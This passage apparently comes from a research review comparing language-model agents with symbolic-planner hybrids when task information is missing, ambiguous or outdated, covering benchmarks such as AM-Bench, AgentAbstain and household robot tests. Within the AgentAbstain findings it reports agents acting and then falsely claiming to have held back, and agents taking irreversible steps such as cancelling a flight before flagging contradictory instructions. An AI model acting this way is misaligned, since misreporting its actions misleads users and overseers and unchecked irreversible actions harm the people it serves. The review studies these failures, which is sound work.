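Most of these models solved all the tool-use tasks when given complete instructions. The fall from 100% is not very informative, because Pu and colleagues chose solvable tasks and then chose variants so that half were outcome-critical. The effect of asking is more informative. Three of the four models that attempted the coding tasks rarely asked questions, perhaps because a codebase often contains the answer, but GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking. However, a language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs in which it asked any.

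Agents ask fewer questions when the prompt discourages interruptions. When the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised its partial-completion score by 26 points. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised the score by 17 points.

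Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated the kinds of gap more finely. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (inputs and sources) or a constraint (a rule about what the agent may do) was ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

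| Gap in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
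| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask got no credit. The last column corrects for this by replacing the score of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average score on the complete instructions. If those runs were otherwise typical, agents asked in an estimated 31% of runs with a missing goal but only 4% of runs with a missing constraint.

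The zero for missing constraints overstates the failure, because the scorer applied rules the agents had never seen, such as a ban on opening certain data. A person with the same instructions might not have asked either. Even so, users can't rely on agents to ask about rules the users forgot to mention.

Missing goals did more damage than ambiguous ones before the estimate accounted for answers, but less afterwards. Agents apparently notice missing information more easily than vague wording. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that replacing details with wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

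How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With the same models and incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A low rate of asking may therefore come from the harness as much as from the model.

### Acting when they should stop

A test made up only of incomplete tasks would reward an agent that always asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change, such as a removed parameter, an added contradiction or a failing tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

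Seventeen models attempted pairs of tasks, each consisting of a task they should carry out and a flawed version on which they should hold back. On average, they completed 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and held back on 59.1% of the flawed versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, the highest score, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Models that could do a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on its flawed version, which suggests that better task-solving alone won't make models hold back when they should.

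Models averaged 61% on pairs involving absent or failing tools, but 40% on pairs involving missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. A model can check the list of tools to see whether one is absent, but it has no such list for information the user left out.

The failures varied in seriousness. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output.

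In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They then invited the model to act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop, an online-shopping simulation.

The rest of the record explains much of this. If the agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, opening the safe is an obvious next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the recent steps suggested what to do next, and in 28.9% when a real choice remained. Opening a safe has almost no downside, so guessing can be reasonable in that case under the rule above.

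Language-model agents can recognise that information is missing and still act without it. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, but then treated its own earlier click on grey curtains as evidence that the user wanted grey, and bought them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop and acknowledged before 920 of them that the task was missing. A language-model judge classified all 920 as dependent on the missing details.

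### Facts the agent could have looked up

Asking the user is the wrong fix for many failures, because the answer is already in the environment or even in the agent's own history. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, examined 30 failed runs by a ReAct agent with GPT-5 mini in ALFWorld and 30 in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. They checked whether the agent had the information it needed when it took actions that changed something, such as placing an order.

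| Cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had never obtained the information | 8 | 11 |
| The agent had seen it but didn't use it | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 2 | 9 |

In AppWorld, an agent that had to delete a payment card from every app deleted it from one and never checked the others. In ALFWorld, most failures came from information the agent had already seen, which supports keeping an orderly record of facts.

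ACCORD adds a second language-model agent that runs before every action that would change something. This agent searches the history for relevant facts and can look up others, but can't change anything itself. It then approves or rejects the action and passes any conflicting evidence back to the main agent. This check works much like SCLPlan's precondition check, except that a language model decides what is relevant and nobody has to write the rules.

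With GPT-5 mini, ACCORD raised the success rate from 63.7% to 78.0% on AppWorld's normal tasks, from 42.0% to 62.6% on its harder ones, and from 70.6% to 78.0% on 109 ALFWorld games. On the harder AppWorld tasks, most of the gain came from prompting the main agent to explore first and inspect contents instead of guessing, which alone raised the success rate to 60.4%. On the normal tasks, the same prompt raised it to 72.0%, and the second agent added another 6 points. Asking the model to criticise its own actions without looking anything up made it perform slightly worse than plain ReAct.

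### Three meanings of "no plan found"

Pure agents often fail to notice a gap, or notice it and carry on. A symbolic planner can't carry on, because without a complete path to the goal it returns no plan. This is an explicit signal that something is wrong, but it has at least three possible meanings:

| Meaning | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Nobody recorded where the mug is | Look for it, or ask |
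| The description is faulty | The domain file has no rule for closing the microwave | Repair the file |
| The task is infeasible | The house has no mug | Decline and explain |

A language model can leave the same kinds of gap when it writes the files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete starting facts as errors that can make a problem invalid or unsolvable.

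One way to narrow down the cause is to add a guess to the problem file and run the planner again. If the robot's task becomes solvable when the file places the mug in a particular cabinet, the mug's missing location was the only obstacle. If no location helps, something else is wrong, perhaps a missing rule. But this test can't distinguish a mug in an unknown place from one that doesn't exist, because adding an imaginary mug to the file also makes the task solvable. Only searching or asking can settle that, and a search for an absent object may have no clear stopping point.

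How reliably "no plan found" indicates an infeasible task depends on how often the language model's files are wrong. Suppose that 5% of tasks are infeasible and the model writes a file with no solution for 30% of the feasible ones. The planner then finds no plan for 5% + 0.95 × 30% = 33.5% of tasks, and only about 15% of those are infeasible. If faulty files were ten times rarer, the share would be 64%. The 30% rate is realistic for some systems. In DUPLEX's household tests, the gain from repair suggests that the planner initially found no plan for about a third of the tasks even though they were feasible.

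Understandably, then, developers tend to treat the signal as a fault to fix. *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the language model to repair an "unsolvable" pair of files and answer only with PDDL, so the model cannot reply that a fact is missing or that the task can't be done. The prompts in the Coin Collector study by Huang and colleagues state that the problem may not be solvable with the given information, and instruct the model in that case to choose a smaller subgoal or infer what is missing. None of these prompts offers the option of asking or declining.

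A planner can detect a gap in the task information only if the language model has not already filled it. For example, o3-mini filled a gap by inventing a location for the lettuce, and a model fills the gap in an ambiguous request as soon as it writes a goal.

The signal is most useful when the description is complete and correct. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models English descriptions of 50 tasks, including all the action rules, and checked the answers against hidden PDDL files. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The systems, which covered four models and nine ways of prompting or organising them, identified these tasks as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of their attempts. They also almost never called a solvable task impossible, so they seem to have treated every task as solvable.

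Given enough time, a planner with the hidden files could prove that such tasks are impossible, and CGAP's search can prove the same under its tool rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues didn't test a hybrid, which would first have to write the files itself. A hybrid would probably miss fewer impossible tasks than the pure language-model systems did, but reject more possible ones.

### Questions that would change the plan

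A formal description can also help an agent choose what to ask. *QuestBench* (2025) contains planning problems in PDDL with some starting facts left out. The language model has to decide whether it knows enough to choose a plan and, if not, which yes-or-no question about a missing fact would let it do so. A planner could help by solving the problem once with the fact true and once with it false. If the same plan works both times, the agent doesn't need to ask about that fact.

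With many unknown facts, this becomes expensive, because ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations. Fang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *MINT*, present a system that explores only the differences that could change the agent's next action. Suppose an agent is crossing a grid and meets an unfamiliar object, which might give a bonus, impose a penalty or block the way. MINT then works as follows:

1. It starts a tree with everything the object might be.
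2. A neural network, trained beforehand by trial and error, estimates how good each action would be and how much that depends on what the object is.
3. If the uncertainty could change which action is best, the program splits the possibilities, first by the kind of effect and then by its size. Otherwise that branch ends.
4. A language model merges the branches that lead to the same action and writes a yes-or-no question to separate the rest.
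5. The answer removes some branches, and MINT asks again if more than one action is still in contention.

In step 3, the program splits a branch when

$$g \le \lambda\sigma,$$

where $g$ is the estimated lead of the best action over the next best, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in the best action's value, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Say that crossing the object's square is worth 9 points, going around it is worth 8, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the value of crossing is uncertain by 3 points, the object's nature matters and the tree grows. If it is uncertain by only 0.2 points, the agent crosses without asking.

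Fang and colleagues tested MINT in three simulated worlds, where a fully informed language model answered its questions. On a grid with five unknown objects, MINT earned an average reward of 9.69, compared with 8.61 for the best of three language models planning alone. In a drone rescue, it found the main target in every run and a hidden second target in 95% of runs, compared with 11% for o3-mini, the language model that found the hidden target most often. But the language models planning alone couldn't ask questions, so the gap mostly shows how much the answers helped.

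The only comparison between two ways of asking comes from a modified Pacman game. An agent simpler than MINT requested the expert's next move whenever it was unsure. It asked 27.1 questions per game and earned 422 points. MINT asked 6.8 questions, a quarter as many, and earned 435 points. The difference in points is well within the variation between runs.

MINT uses a neural network to choose actions in the grid and in Pacman, and a language model to plan the drone's route. Its results support asking about what would change the plan, but because it has no symbolic planner, they don't show that a PDDL planner would choose questions well.

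No study appears to give a hybrid with a symbolic planner and a pure agent the same gaps in information, the same rules and the same opportunity to ask. AM-Bench, LHAW and AgentAbstain include no hybrids. The closest evidence is CGAP's result on ToolSandbox tasks with a missing tool, but that test didn't measure whether agents asked for the input they lacked.

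## Outdated memory and absent objects in household robot tests

A robot that doesn't ask questions has to act on what it remembers, which may be outdated because homes change when the robot isn't there to see it. In October 2026, Muriki and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested a pure agent and two hybrids in the same simulated homes, with the same gaps in their memory, and the pure agent performed better than both hybrids.

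### Seven chores and three kinds of memory

The homes are simulated in Meta's Habitat. Each of the seven chores has several steps. In one chore, the robot turns off the bedroom lights and brings a full jug of water to the living room. In another, it cleans and fills two glasses and sets them out with a white plate.

The robot starts each episode with one of three kinds of memory:

- Accurate memory has the correct locations and states of everything the chore requires.
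- Incomplete memory lacks some of these facts.
- Outdated memory contains facts that used to be true.

The home also varies. In the baseline version, every object the robot needs is present and within reach. The other versions replace an object with an acceptable substitute, remove it, hide it in closed furniture, or add irrelevant objects as distractors. In one episode, the robot remembers the jug being on the dining table, but the jug is in the fridge.

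Some versions don't suit some chores, which leaves 90 combinations of chore, home and memory. Each agent attempted each combination five times, for 1,350 episodes in all. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Luna and the same library of twelve skills.

The pure agent was a ReAct agent that also received images. The two hybrids were VLM-TAMP and Tru-POMDP, which searches for actions that do well across weighted guesses about the goal and the hidden objects.

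### How VLM-TAMP turns subgoals into plans

Yang, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Long-Horizon Task and Motion Planning with Vision Language Models*, designed VLM-TAMP for long kitchen tasks such as making chicken soup. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Task and motion planning combines a symbolic search for actions with a calculation of the movements that carry them out. VLM-TAMP works as follows:

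1. The model receives the instruction, a labelled image, and a list of the objects and how they are arranged. It writes a series of subgoals in English and then translates each one into a PDDL fact.
2. A program checks the next subgoal for mistakes, such as an object that doesn't exist.
3. The planner treats this subgoal as a complete planning problem that starts from the current state. It adds any steps the model left out, such as opening a door, and the robot carries out the plan.
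4. If the planner can't reach the subgoal, the model receives the new state and the actions so far, and writes a new series. Otherwise the program moves on to the next subgoal. It stops when none are left.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to put the mug in the left cabinet and turn off the light. If the model writes only the subgoal `(in mug left-cabinet)`, the planner adds the step of opening the cabinet first, but nothing in the loop adds a subgoal for the light. After the robot puts the mug away, no subgoals remain, so the program stops with the light still on.

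Yang and colleagues' own tests couldn't have revealed this weakness. VLM-TAMP succeeded in 50% to 100% of their soup-making trials, while a version in which the model listed actions directly never succeeded. However, they counted a trial as a success if the system achieved every subgoal the model had written, even if those subgoals were not enough to make soup. They also assumed a correct 3D model of the kitchen.

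Muriki and colleagues kept the subgoals, gave the planner a hand-written PDDL domain file and replaced the motion planning with the shared skills. They judged every agent against a fixed list of requirements for each chore.

### Success and efficiency

| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Share of requirements met | 72% | 51% | 56% |

Muriki and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score for each episode,

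$$C \cdot \frac{A_{\text{ref}}}{\max(A, A_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $C$ is the share of requirements met, $A$ is the number of skills the robot attempted, and $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the number a person used in a demonstration. If the person needed 20 and the robot met three of four requirements in 30, it scores 0.75 × 20/30 = 0.5. The table gives the averages for each kind of memory, and the drop from the score with accurate memory. A negative drop means the score rose.

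| Agent | Accurate | Incomplete | Outdated | Drop, incomplete | Drop, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| VLM-TAMP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Tru-POMDP | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.07 | −0.08 |

### Two answers to "which is more robust?"

ReAct scored highest with all three kinds of memory, though it led Tru-POMDP by only 0.05 with outdated memory. With incomplete memory, ReAct's score fell by 0.16 to 0.55, while VLM-TAMP's rose by 0.02 to 0.39. VLM-TAMP is therefore more robust than ReAct if robustness means a small drop in score, but not if it means a high score despite incomplete memory.

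The answers differ because ReAct made good use of accurate memory, so its performance could drop further when memory was wrong. An agent that ignored its memory would have no drop, and one that often fails for unrelated reasons will have only a small drop, since bad memory doesn't change the result of an episode it would have failed anyway.

Comparing proportions partly corrects for this. ReAct kept 77% of its score when its memory was incomplete. If the hybrids had kept the same share, VLM-TAMP would have scored 0.29 and Tru-POMDP 0.30. Tru-POMDP actually scored 0.32, so it was nearly as sensitive to missing facts as ReAct, even though its score fell less than half as much. VLM-TAMP scored 0.39, so it does look less sensitive.

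Part of ReAct's drop may also have been unavoidable. A robot that doesn't know where the jug is has to look for it, and the extra actions lower its efficiency score even if it finishes the chore. Success rates for each kind of memory would separate failures from longer searches, but the published breakdown has only the combined score.

Surprisingly, the hybrids scored best with outdated memory. Muriki and colleagues suggest that a conflict between memory and observation may trigger exploration or replanning that reveals something useful, though they haven't tested this. That would make sense for VLM-TAMP. When its memory is accurate, each subgoal tends to succeed, so the model gets no second chance to add the light it left out of its list. When the jug isn't where the robot's memory places it, the failure may lead the model to write a new list.

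Chance is another possible explanation. Each average covers 150 episodes. If single-episode scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1, two averages could differ by up to about 0.09 through chance alone. ReAct's drops are well outside this range, but all of the two hybrids' changes from their accurate-memory scores are inside it. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that ReAct depends on good memory than to the claim that hybrids benefit from bad memory.

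### Changes to the home

The next table shows how the efficiency score changed from the baseline home, in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of memory:

| Change to the home | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable substitute | −1.1 | +9.9 | −12.7 |
| Distractors | −2.9 | +13.1 | +1.1 |
| Object absent | −14.0 | smaller fall | smaller fall |
| Object hidden | −18.8 | smaller fall | smaller fall |

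Absent and hidden objects lowered every agent's score, ReAct's most. Even so, ReAct again did not score lowest. Its overall average of 0.59 implies a baseline score of roughly 0.65 to 0.68, and therefore about 0.46 to 0.49 with hidden objects. The hybrids averaged about 0.40 across all homes.

It is hard to see why irrelevant objects would help VLM-TAMP by 13 points, and Muriki and colleagues have no explanation yet. Such a large change in an implausible direction is a reason to be careful with the smaller differences in the same table.

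### How each design fails

Muriki and colleagues used fixed rules to label the errors in every episode. The first eight rows cover failed episodes and the last three cover wasted effort in any episode. An episode can have several labels, and each figure is a percentage of an agent's 450 episodes.

| Error | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found an object but never delivered it | 12.9 | 34.9 | 30.4 |
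| Left out a required action | 20.4 | 32.7 | 24.4 |
| Put an object in the wrong place | 29.3 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Never found a required object | 10.9 | 22.4 | 12.4 |
| Got stuck | 0.9 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Had no usable guess about the goal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Used the wrong object | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Kept trying when it should have given up | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Attempted an action with unmet preconditions | 46.0 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
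| Took unnecessary actions | 26.2 | 18.4 | 52.4 |
| Repeated the same action or sequence | 2.4 | 30.2 | 41.1 |

When an object was absent, ReAct sometimes kept exploring and went back to places it had already searched, as one would expect from a loop with no rule for giving up. It failed to stop in only about 20 of 450 episodes, including some that eventually succeeded. Its most frequent errors had little to do with missing information. It often tried to pick things up before walking over to them, and in one episode it put a package on a side table instead of the center table named in the instruction.

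VLM-TAMP made far fewer precondition errors, which is consistent with having a planner that checks preconditions. It lost more by stopping when its subgoals ran out. In some episodes it achieved every subgoal while an object was still in the wrong room. This weakness comes from breaking the task into subgoals without keeping a formal goal for the whole task, not from symbolic planning in general. LLM-DP gives its planner one goal for the whole task, so it can't stop until that goal is true, though the goal may itself be incomplete. For VLM-TAMP, a final check against the original instruction, with a request for more subgoals if something is missing, might prevent many of these failures.

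In about 80 episodes, Tru-POMDP's language model returned no usable guess about what the user wanted, so the search had nothing to work with and the robot stopped before taking any action. Better prompts or a fallback might fix this. Without those episodes, Tru-POMDP succeeded in 147 of 370 (40%), closer to ReAct's 45%. But Tru-POMDP also took unnecessary actions in half its episodes, so representing uncertainty explicitly didn't make it search efficiently.

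### What counts as success when an object is absent

Muriki and colleagues would like a robot to search the likely places for an absent object, report that it is missing and finish the rest of the chore. But they score only the last part. If the scissors are missing in the package chore, for example, they drop the requirements that involve scissors. A robot that ignores the scissors without telling the user then scores as well as one that reports them missing, or better if it saves time by skipping the search. These episodes therefore measure whether an absent object disrupts the rest of the chore, but provide little evidence of whether the agent recognises an infeasible request.

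Even a model that recognises an object is missing may still produce the wrong goal. *HEAL* (2025), a study of false assumptions in language-model robots, gives an example in which the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it in a home with no cat. The model output a note that the goal couldn't be fulfilled, followed by a formal goal of picking up a pair of trousers. A symbolic planner would have planned for the trousers without flagging an error.

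*Vision to Geometry* (2025) provides a better example with 3DSPMR, an agent that keeps a spatial record of where it has been. Asked about lamps in a bedroom that didn't exist, it found lamps in the living room, noticed that this was the wrong room, explored the remaining relevant areas and then declared the task infeasible. The record gave it a natural stopping point, which ReAct's loop lacks. The example doesn't show how often 3DSPMR gets this right.

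### How far to trust the ranking

ReAct's lead of 12 to 13 points in overall success is too large to be explained by chance in single episodes. It is less certain that the lead would carry over to other chores, since only seven were tested.

The bigger doubt is that the ranking may partly reflect how well each agent suited the software used in the tests. Muriki and colleagues built all three agents, but PARTNR-Planner, the software that supplied the robot's skills, already included a ReAct agent, which they extended. They had to adapt the two hybrids, VLM-TAMP and Tru-POMDP, from other settings. VLM-TAMP lost the motion planner that had let it clear obstacles. Tru-POMDP needed new rules for exploring and for changing the state of objects, and it worked from text while the other two agents also used images.

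The chores probably suited ReAct too. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, where Tru-POMDP beat ReAct, the requests were vague and the robot only had to find and move objects. The Georgia Tech instructions name most of the objects and destinations, so weighing several possible goals helps less. They also require the robot to remember extra steps, such as switching off lights. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a much older model than GPT-5.6 Luna, and the stronger model may have helped the pure agent more.

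Hybrids did better in other recent household tests. SCLPlan, the hybrid from Byrd and colleagues, completed all ten tasks on a real robot, while a language model planning without the symbolic parts completed five. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid in simulated homes. Its language model writes the goal as a list of conditions and the action rules as short Python functions. The robot explores until it has seen every object in the goal, and then a program searches for a plan. The hybrid completed 85.1% of tasks in familiar settings (compared with 55.2% for ReAct), 71.4% with unfamiliar objects (21.7% for ReAct) and 74.7% of unfamiliar tasks (53.7% for ReAct).

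TESS avoids two of the problems in the Georgia Tech test. It checks progress against the whole goal, so it can't stop early the way VLM-TAMP does. It also starts with only what the robot can see, so it can't act on outdated memories. If an object didn't exist, though, it would have to search every possible hiding place. These results suggest that the loss at Georgia Tech is specific to two hybrids in one setting, and that a hybrid with a better stopping rule could do well in similar homes.

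### Facts that become true again

Deleting a remembered fact when it turns out to be false can be a mistake in a home where people have routines. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which one resident fell ill, recovered and later fell ill again. A glass that was normally in the kitchen might be on a bedside table during the sick days. Nobody told the robot about the illness, and it had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms.

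The simplest method used no language model. It remembered every room where the robot had seen an object and tried the most recent first. Across ten households, its first choice was right 82.1% of the time. Two methods in which Qwen3.8-27B wrote summaries each night, and chose rooms using only those summaries, scored 77.0% and 76.0%. When the same model could read the full history of sightings, it scored about 85%, whether or not it also wrote summaries. (The difference from the simple rule is within the noise.)

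Comparing the two illnesses shows what each method had kept from the first. For objects that changed rooms, the simple rule's accuracy fell by 59 points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 points on the first day of the second. The accuracy of the two summary methods fell about as much both times, by 51 and then 48 points for one and by 66 and then 63 for the other. When Wang and Srivastava deleted all sightings from the first illness, the simple rule's improvement disappeared.

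A week after the first recovery, the summaries contained 426 notes placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, but none recorded that anyone was sick. Most placed the object there at a certain time of day, or always. The model had to select what to keep before there was any way to tell what would matter later.

This matters for hybrids because a problem file normally holds one current location for each object. When the robot finds the cabinet empty, the program can remove the old location from the problem file but should keep it in a separate history, as a good place to look next time. The evidence is thin, since the test of the second illness included only three households. Storage is not an obstacle, because the raw sightings take up less than 75 kilobytes a day.

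### Fixed plans and stale notes

Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, broke the assumptions of classical planning one at a time. Their test, from February 2026, is a version of an old puzzle in which a monkey stacks boxes to reach a banana. In one variant, the monkey can't see a box's size from a distance. In another, a box may partly collapse when the monkey climbs on it. A third combines the two. These are the success rates at medium difficulty, from 100 trials each:

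| Agent | Original puzzle | Sizes hidden | Boxes collapse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate reasoning or plan | 86% | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| Fixed plan | 85% | 60% | 40% | 12% |
| ReAct | 87% | 86% | 57% | 68% |
| Revisable plan, with notes | 85% | 100% | 67% | 89% |

All four agents started with almost the same performance, so comparing their final performance or how far it dropped leads to the same conclusion about which is more robust. The agent with a revisable plan did well, unlike the one with a fixed plan, which did badly.

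Once the assumptions failed, the fixed-plan agent still succeeded 94% to 98% of the time on the easy variants. It solved none of the hard variants, but it had solved none of the hard original puzzles either. Jia and colleagues write that the agent's success fell to nearly zero, but the easy and hard results don't show that drop.

The agent with no plan was about as fragile as the agent with one, so the plan itself doesn't seem to have caused the fragility. Thinking again as the situation changed helped. An agent with notes and optional reasoning solved 39% of the hard original puzzles and 22% to 32% of the hard variants. When it could also request a new plan at any time, it solved 66% of the originals and 32% to 56% of the variants.

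Language models wrote all of these plans. Jia and colleagues didn't test a classical planner, though they argue that such planners can't solve the variants at all. A symbolic planner that replans each time its plan fails would have the same chance to recover as the best agent here. Their results count against systems that plan once and never revise the plan, and few of the hybrids in household tests work that way.

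Notes could also lower the success rate. At medium difficulty, with collapsing boxes, the agent with optional reasoning solved 82% of the puzzles without notes and 47% with them. Jia and colleagues think this is because a note about a box's height becomes false when the box collapses, and the agent doesn't always delete the note.

### Testing the world before planning

All of these agents discover outdated information by accident, when something fails or looks different. An agent can also go looking for it. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, present InfoSeeker, a pure language-model agent that repeats three steps:

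1. The model chooses actions whose only purpose is to test its understanding of the world.
2. It summarises what the results showed.
3. It writes a plan for the task and carries it out.

If a robot's controls are reversed, so that "left" moves it right, an agent that assumes the controls work may treat each failure as a route problem and keep trying new routes. InfoSeeker first tries all four directions, notes where each one leads, and uses the results to plan.

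Fang and Ke ran each task in a normal version and an altered version, in which something was wrong or unknown. The table shows success in the normal version first, then in the altered one. LLM3 is an earlier agent that rewrites its plan after a failure.

| What was wrong or unknown | ReAct, Gemini Flash 2.0 | LLM3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | InfoSeeker, Gemini Flash 2.0 | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
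| Robot arm always misses by the same amount | 48% → 2% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 22% |
| Reversed controls | 100% → 18% | 96% → 4% | 100% → 46% | 92% → 44% |
| Wrong labels on paint tubes | 48% → 2% | 64% → 6% | 76% → 14% | 84% → 36% |
| Whether a block is already in storage, one stack | 68% → 22% | 76% → 6% | 82% → 62% | 84% → 34% |
| The same, several stacks | 30% → 6% | 50% → 26% | 42% → 34% | 38% → 26% |

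Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini Flash 2.0, where InfoSeeker scored 80% and LLM3 scored 6%. With GPT-4o, the gap on the same task was only 10 points. On the task with several stacks, InfoSeeker had no advantage over the better of two versions of LLM3. Gemini Flash 2.0 and GPT-4o are now old, and a current model might run such tests without being told to.

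Still, a warning alone did little for the older models. On the task with one stack, Fang and Ke gave the other agents the same description of what might be uncertain, but ReAct's score in the altered version rose only from 22% to 28%, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker.

A symbolic planner with the wrong rule for "left" would fail in much the same way as LLM3, returning one valid route after another. InfoSeeker has no planner, but a hybrid could use the same kind of test to correct its domain file before planning. The time this takes depends on the task. Trying four directions is quick, but a household robot that rechecked every cabinet before every chore would spend much of its time on those checks.

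## What a fair test of robustness requires

A hybrid may beat a pure agent because it had better rules, more attempts or more computation, rather than because of its symbolic planner. Even if the planner caused the lead, it may help just as much when no information is missing, in which case it makes the agent better but not more robust. To separate these explanations, a test has to vary the planner and the missing information independently and keep everything else the same.

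### Equal information and computation

Both agents should start with the same action rules, worked examples, record of the world and error messages. In the LLM-DP comparison, the hybrid had a correct domain file, while ReAct had only two solved games. A simple remedy is to put the domain file in the pure agent's prompt, or to translate its rules into English, as Shrestha and colleagues did with the phone settings. Resets should also be available to both agents or neither, because they provide information: PDDLego+ could undo a failed plan and still keep the information the plan had revealed.

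*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* compares models that write plans directly with a system that writes PDDL and leaves the search to Fast Downward, but warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison.

If the aim is to explain why a hybrid does better, the pure agent should be given the rules in the hybrid's domain file. If it then does equally well, the hybrid's lead came from the rules and not from the search. Withholding the file is reasonable if the aim is to choose between two finished products, since making good use of a domain file is arguably the point of a hybrid, but the comparison should then include the days an expert spent writing the file.

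Hybrids also tend to call the language model for extra jobs, such as writing files, repairing them and checking results. A pure agent with the same budget could check its own work or try again. Evaluators should therefore give both agents the same limit on tokens or money, and report success at several limits, because which design is better may depend on the budget.

### Replacing only the planner

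The best way to test the planner's contribution is to replace it with a language model and leave the rest of the hybrid unchanged, as Shrestha and colleagues did with CGAP.

To measure robustness, a team has to run both versions with complete and incomplete information. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Complete | Incomplete | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
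| Language model in its place | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| Gain from the planner | 8 points | 11 points | 3 points |

The planner adds 11 points when information is missing and 8 points when it is complete. Only the 3-point difference is evidence that the planner helps with missing information in particular.

This comparison assumes that a formalizer leaves the search to the planner, which isn't always true. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 cases in which a model had to write a program to find the answer. In 85% of them, the model had already started solving the problem in its reasoning, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of the programs then solved the problem again from scratch, but 9% took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning. The success of such a program can be credited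 to the solver even though the model found the answer, and the solver no longer guards against the model's mistakes. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed an answer were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently.

The problem seems smaller for PDDL than for other formal languages. Models writing PDDL spent only 4% of their reasoning on solving, although Amonkar and colleagues tested PDDL only on block stacking. They also tried replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the real values only to the finished program, which removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy. A team testing a household hybrid could do the same with the locations of objects.

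### Matched versions of each task

Each task should come in versions that differ in one respect. The mug task could have a complete version and others in which the mug's location is missing or outdated, a rule is missing, the request doesn't say which cabinet to use, or there is no mug. Agents should get the same number of attempts at every version.

The team can prove that the impossible versions have no plan by exhaustively searching the true PDDL description. An agent should get credit on these versions only if it reports the problem and completes whatever else it can. The team also has to count how often the agent declines a possible task.

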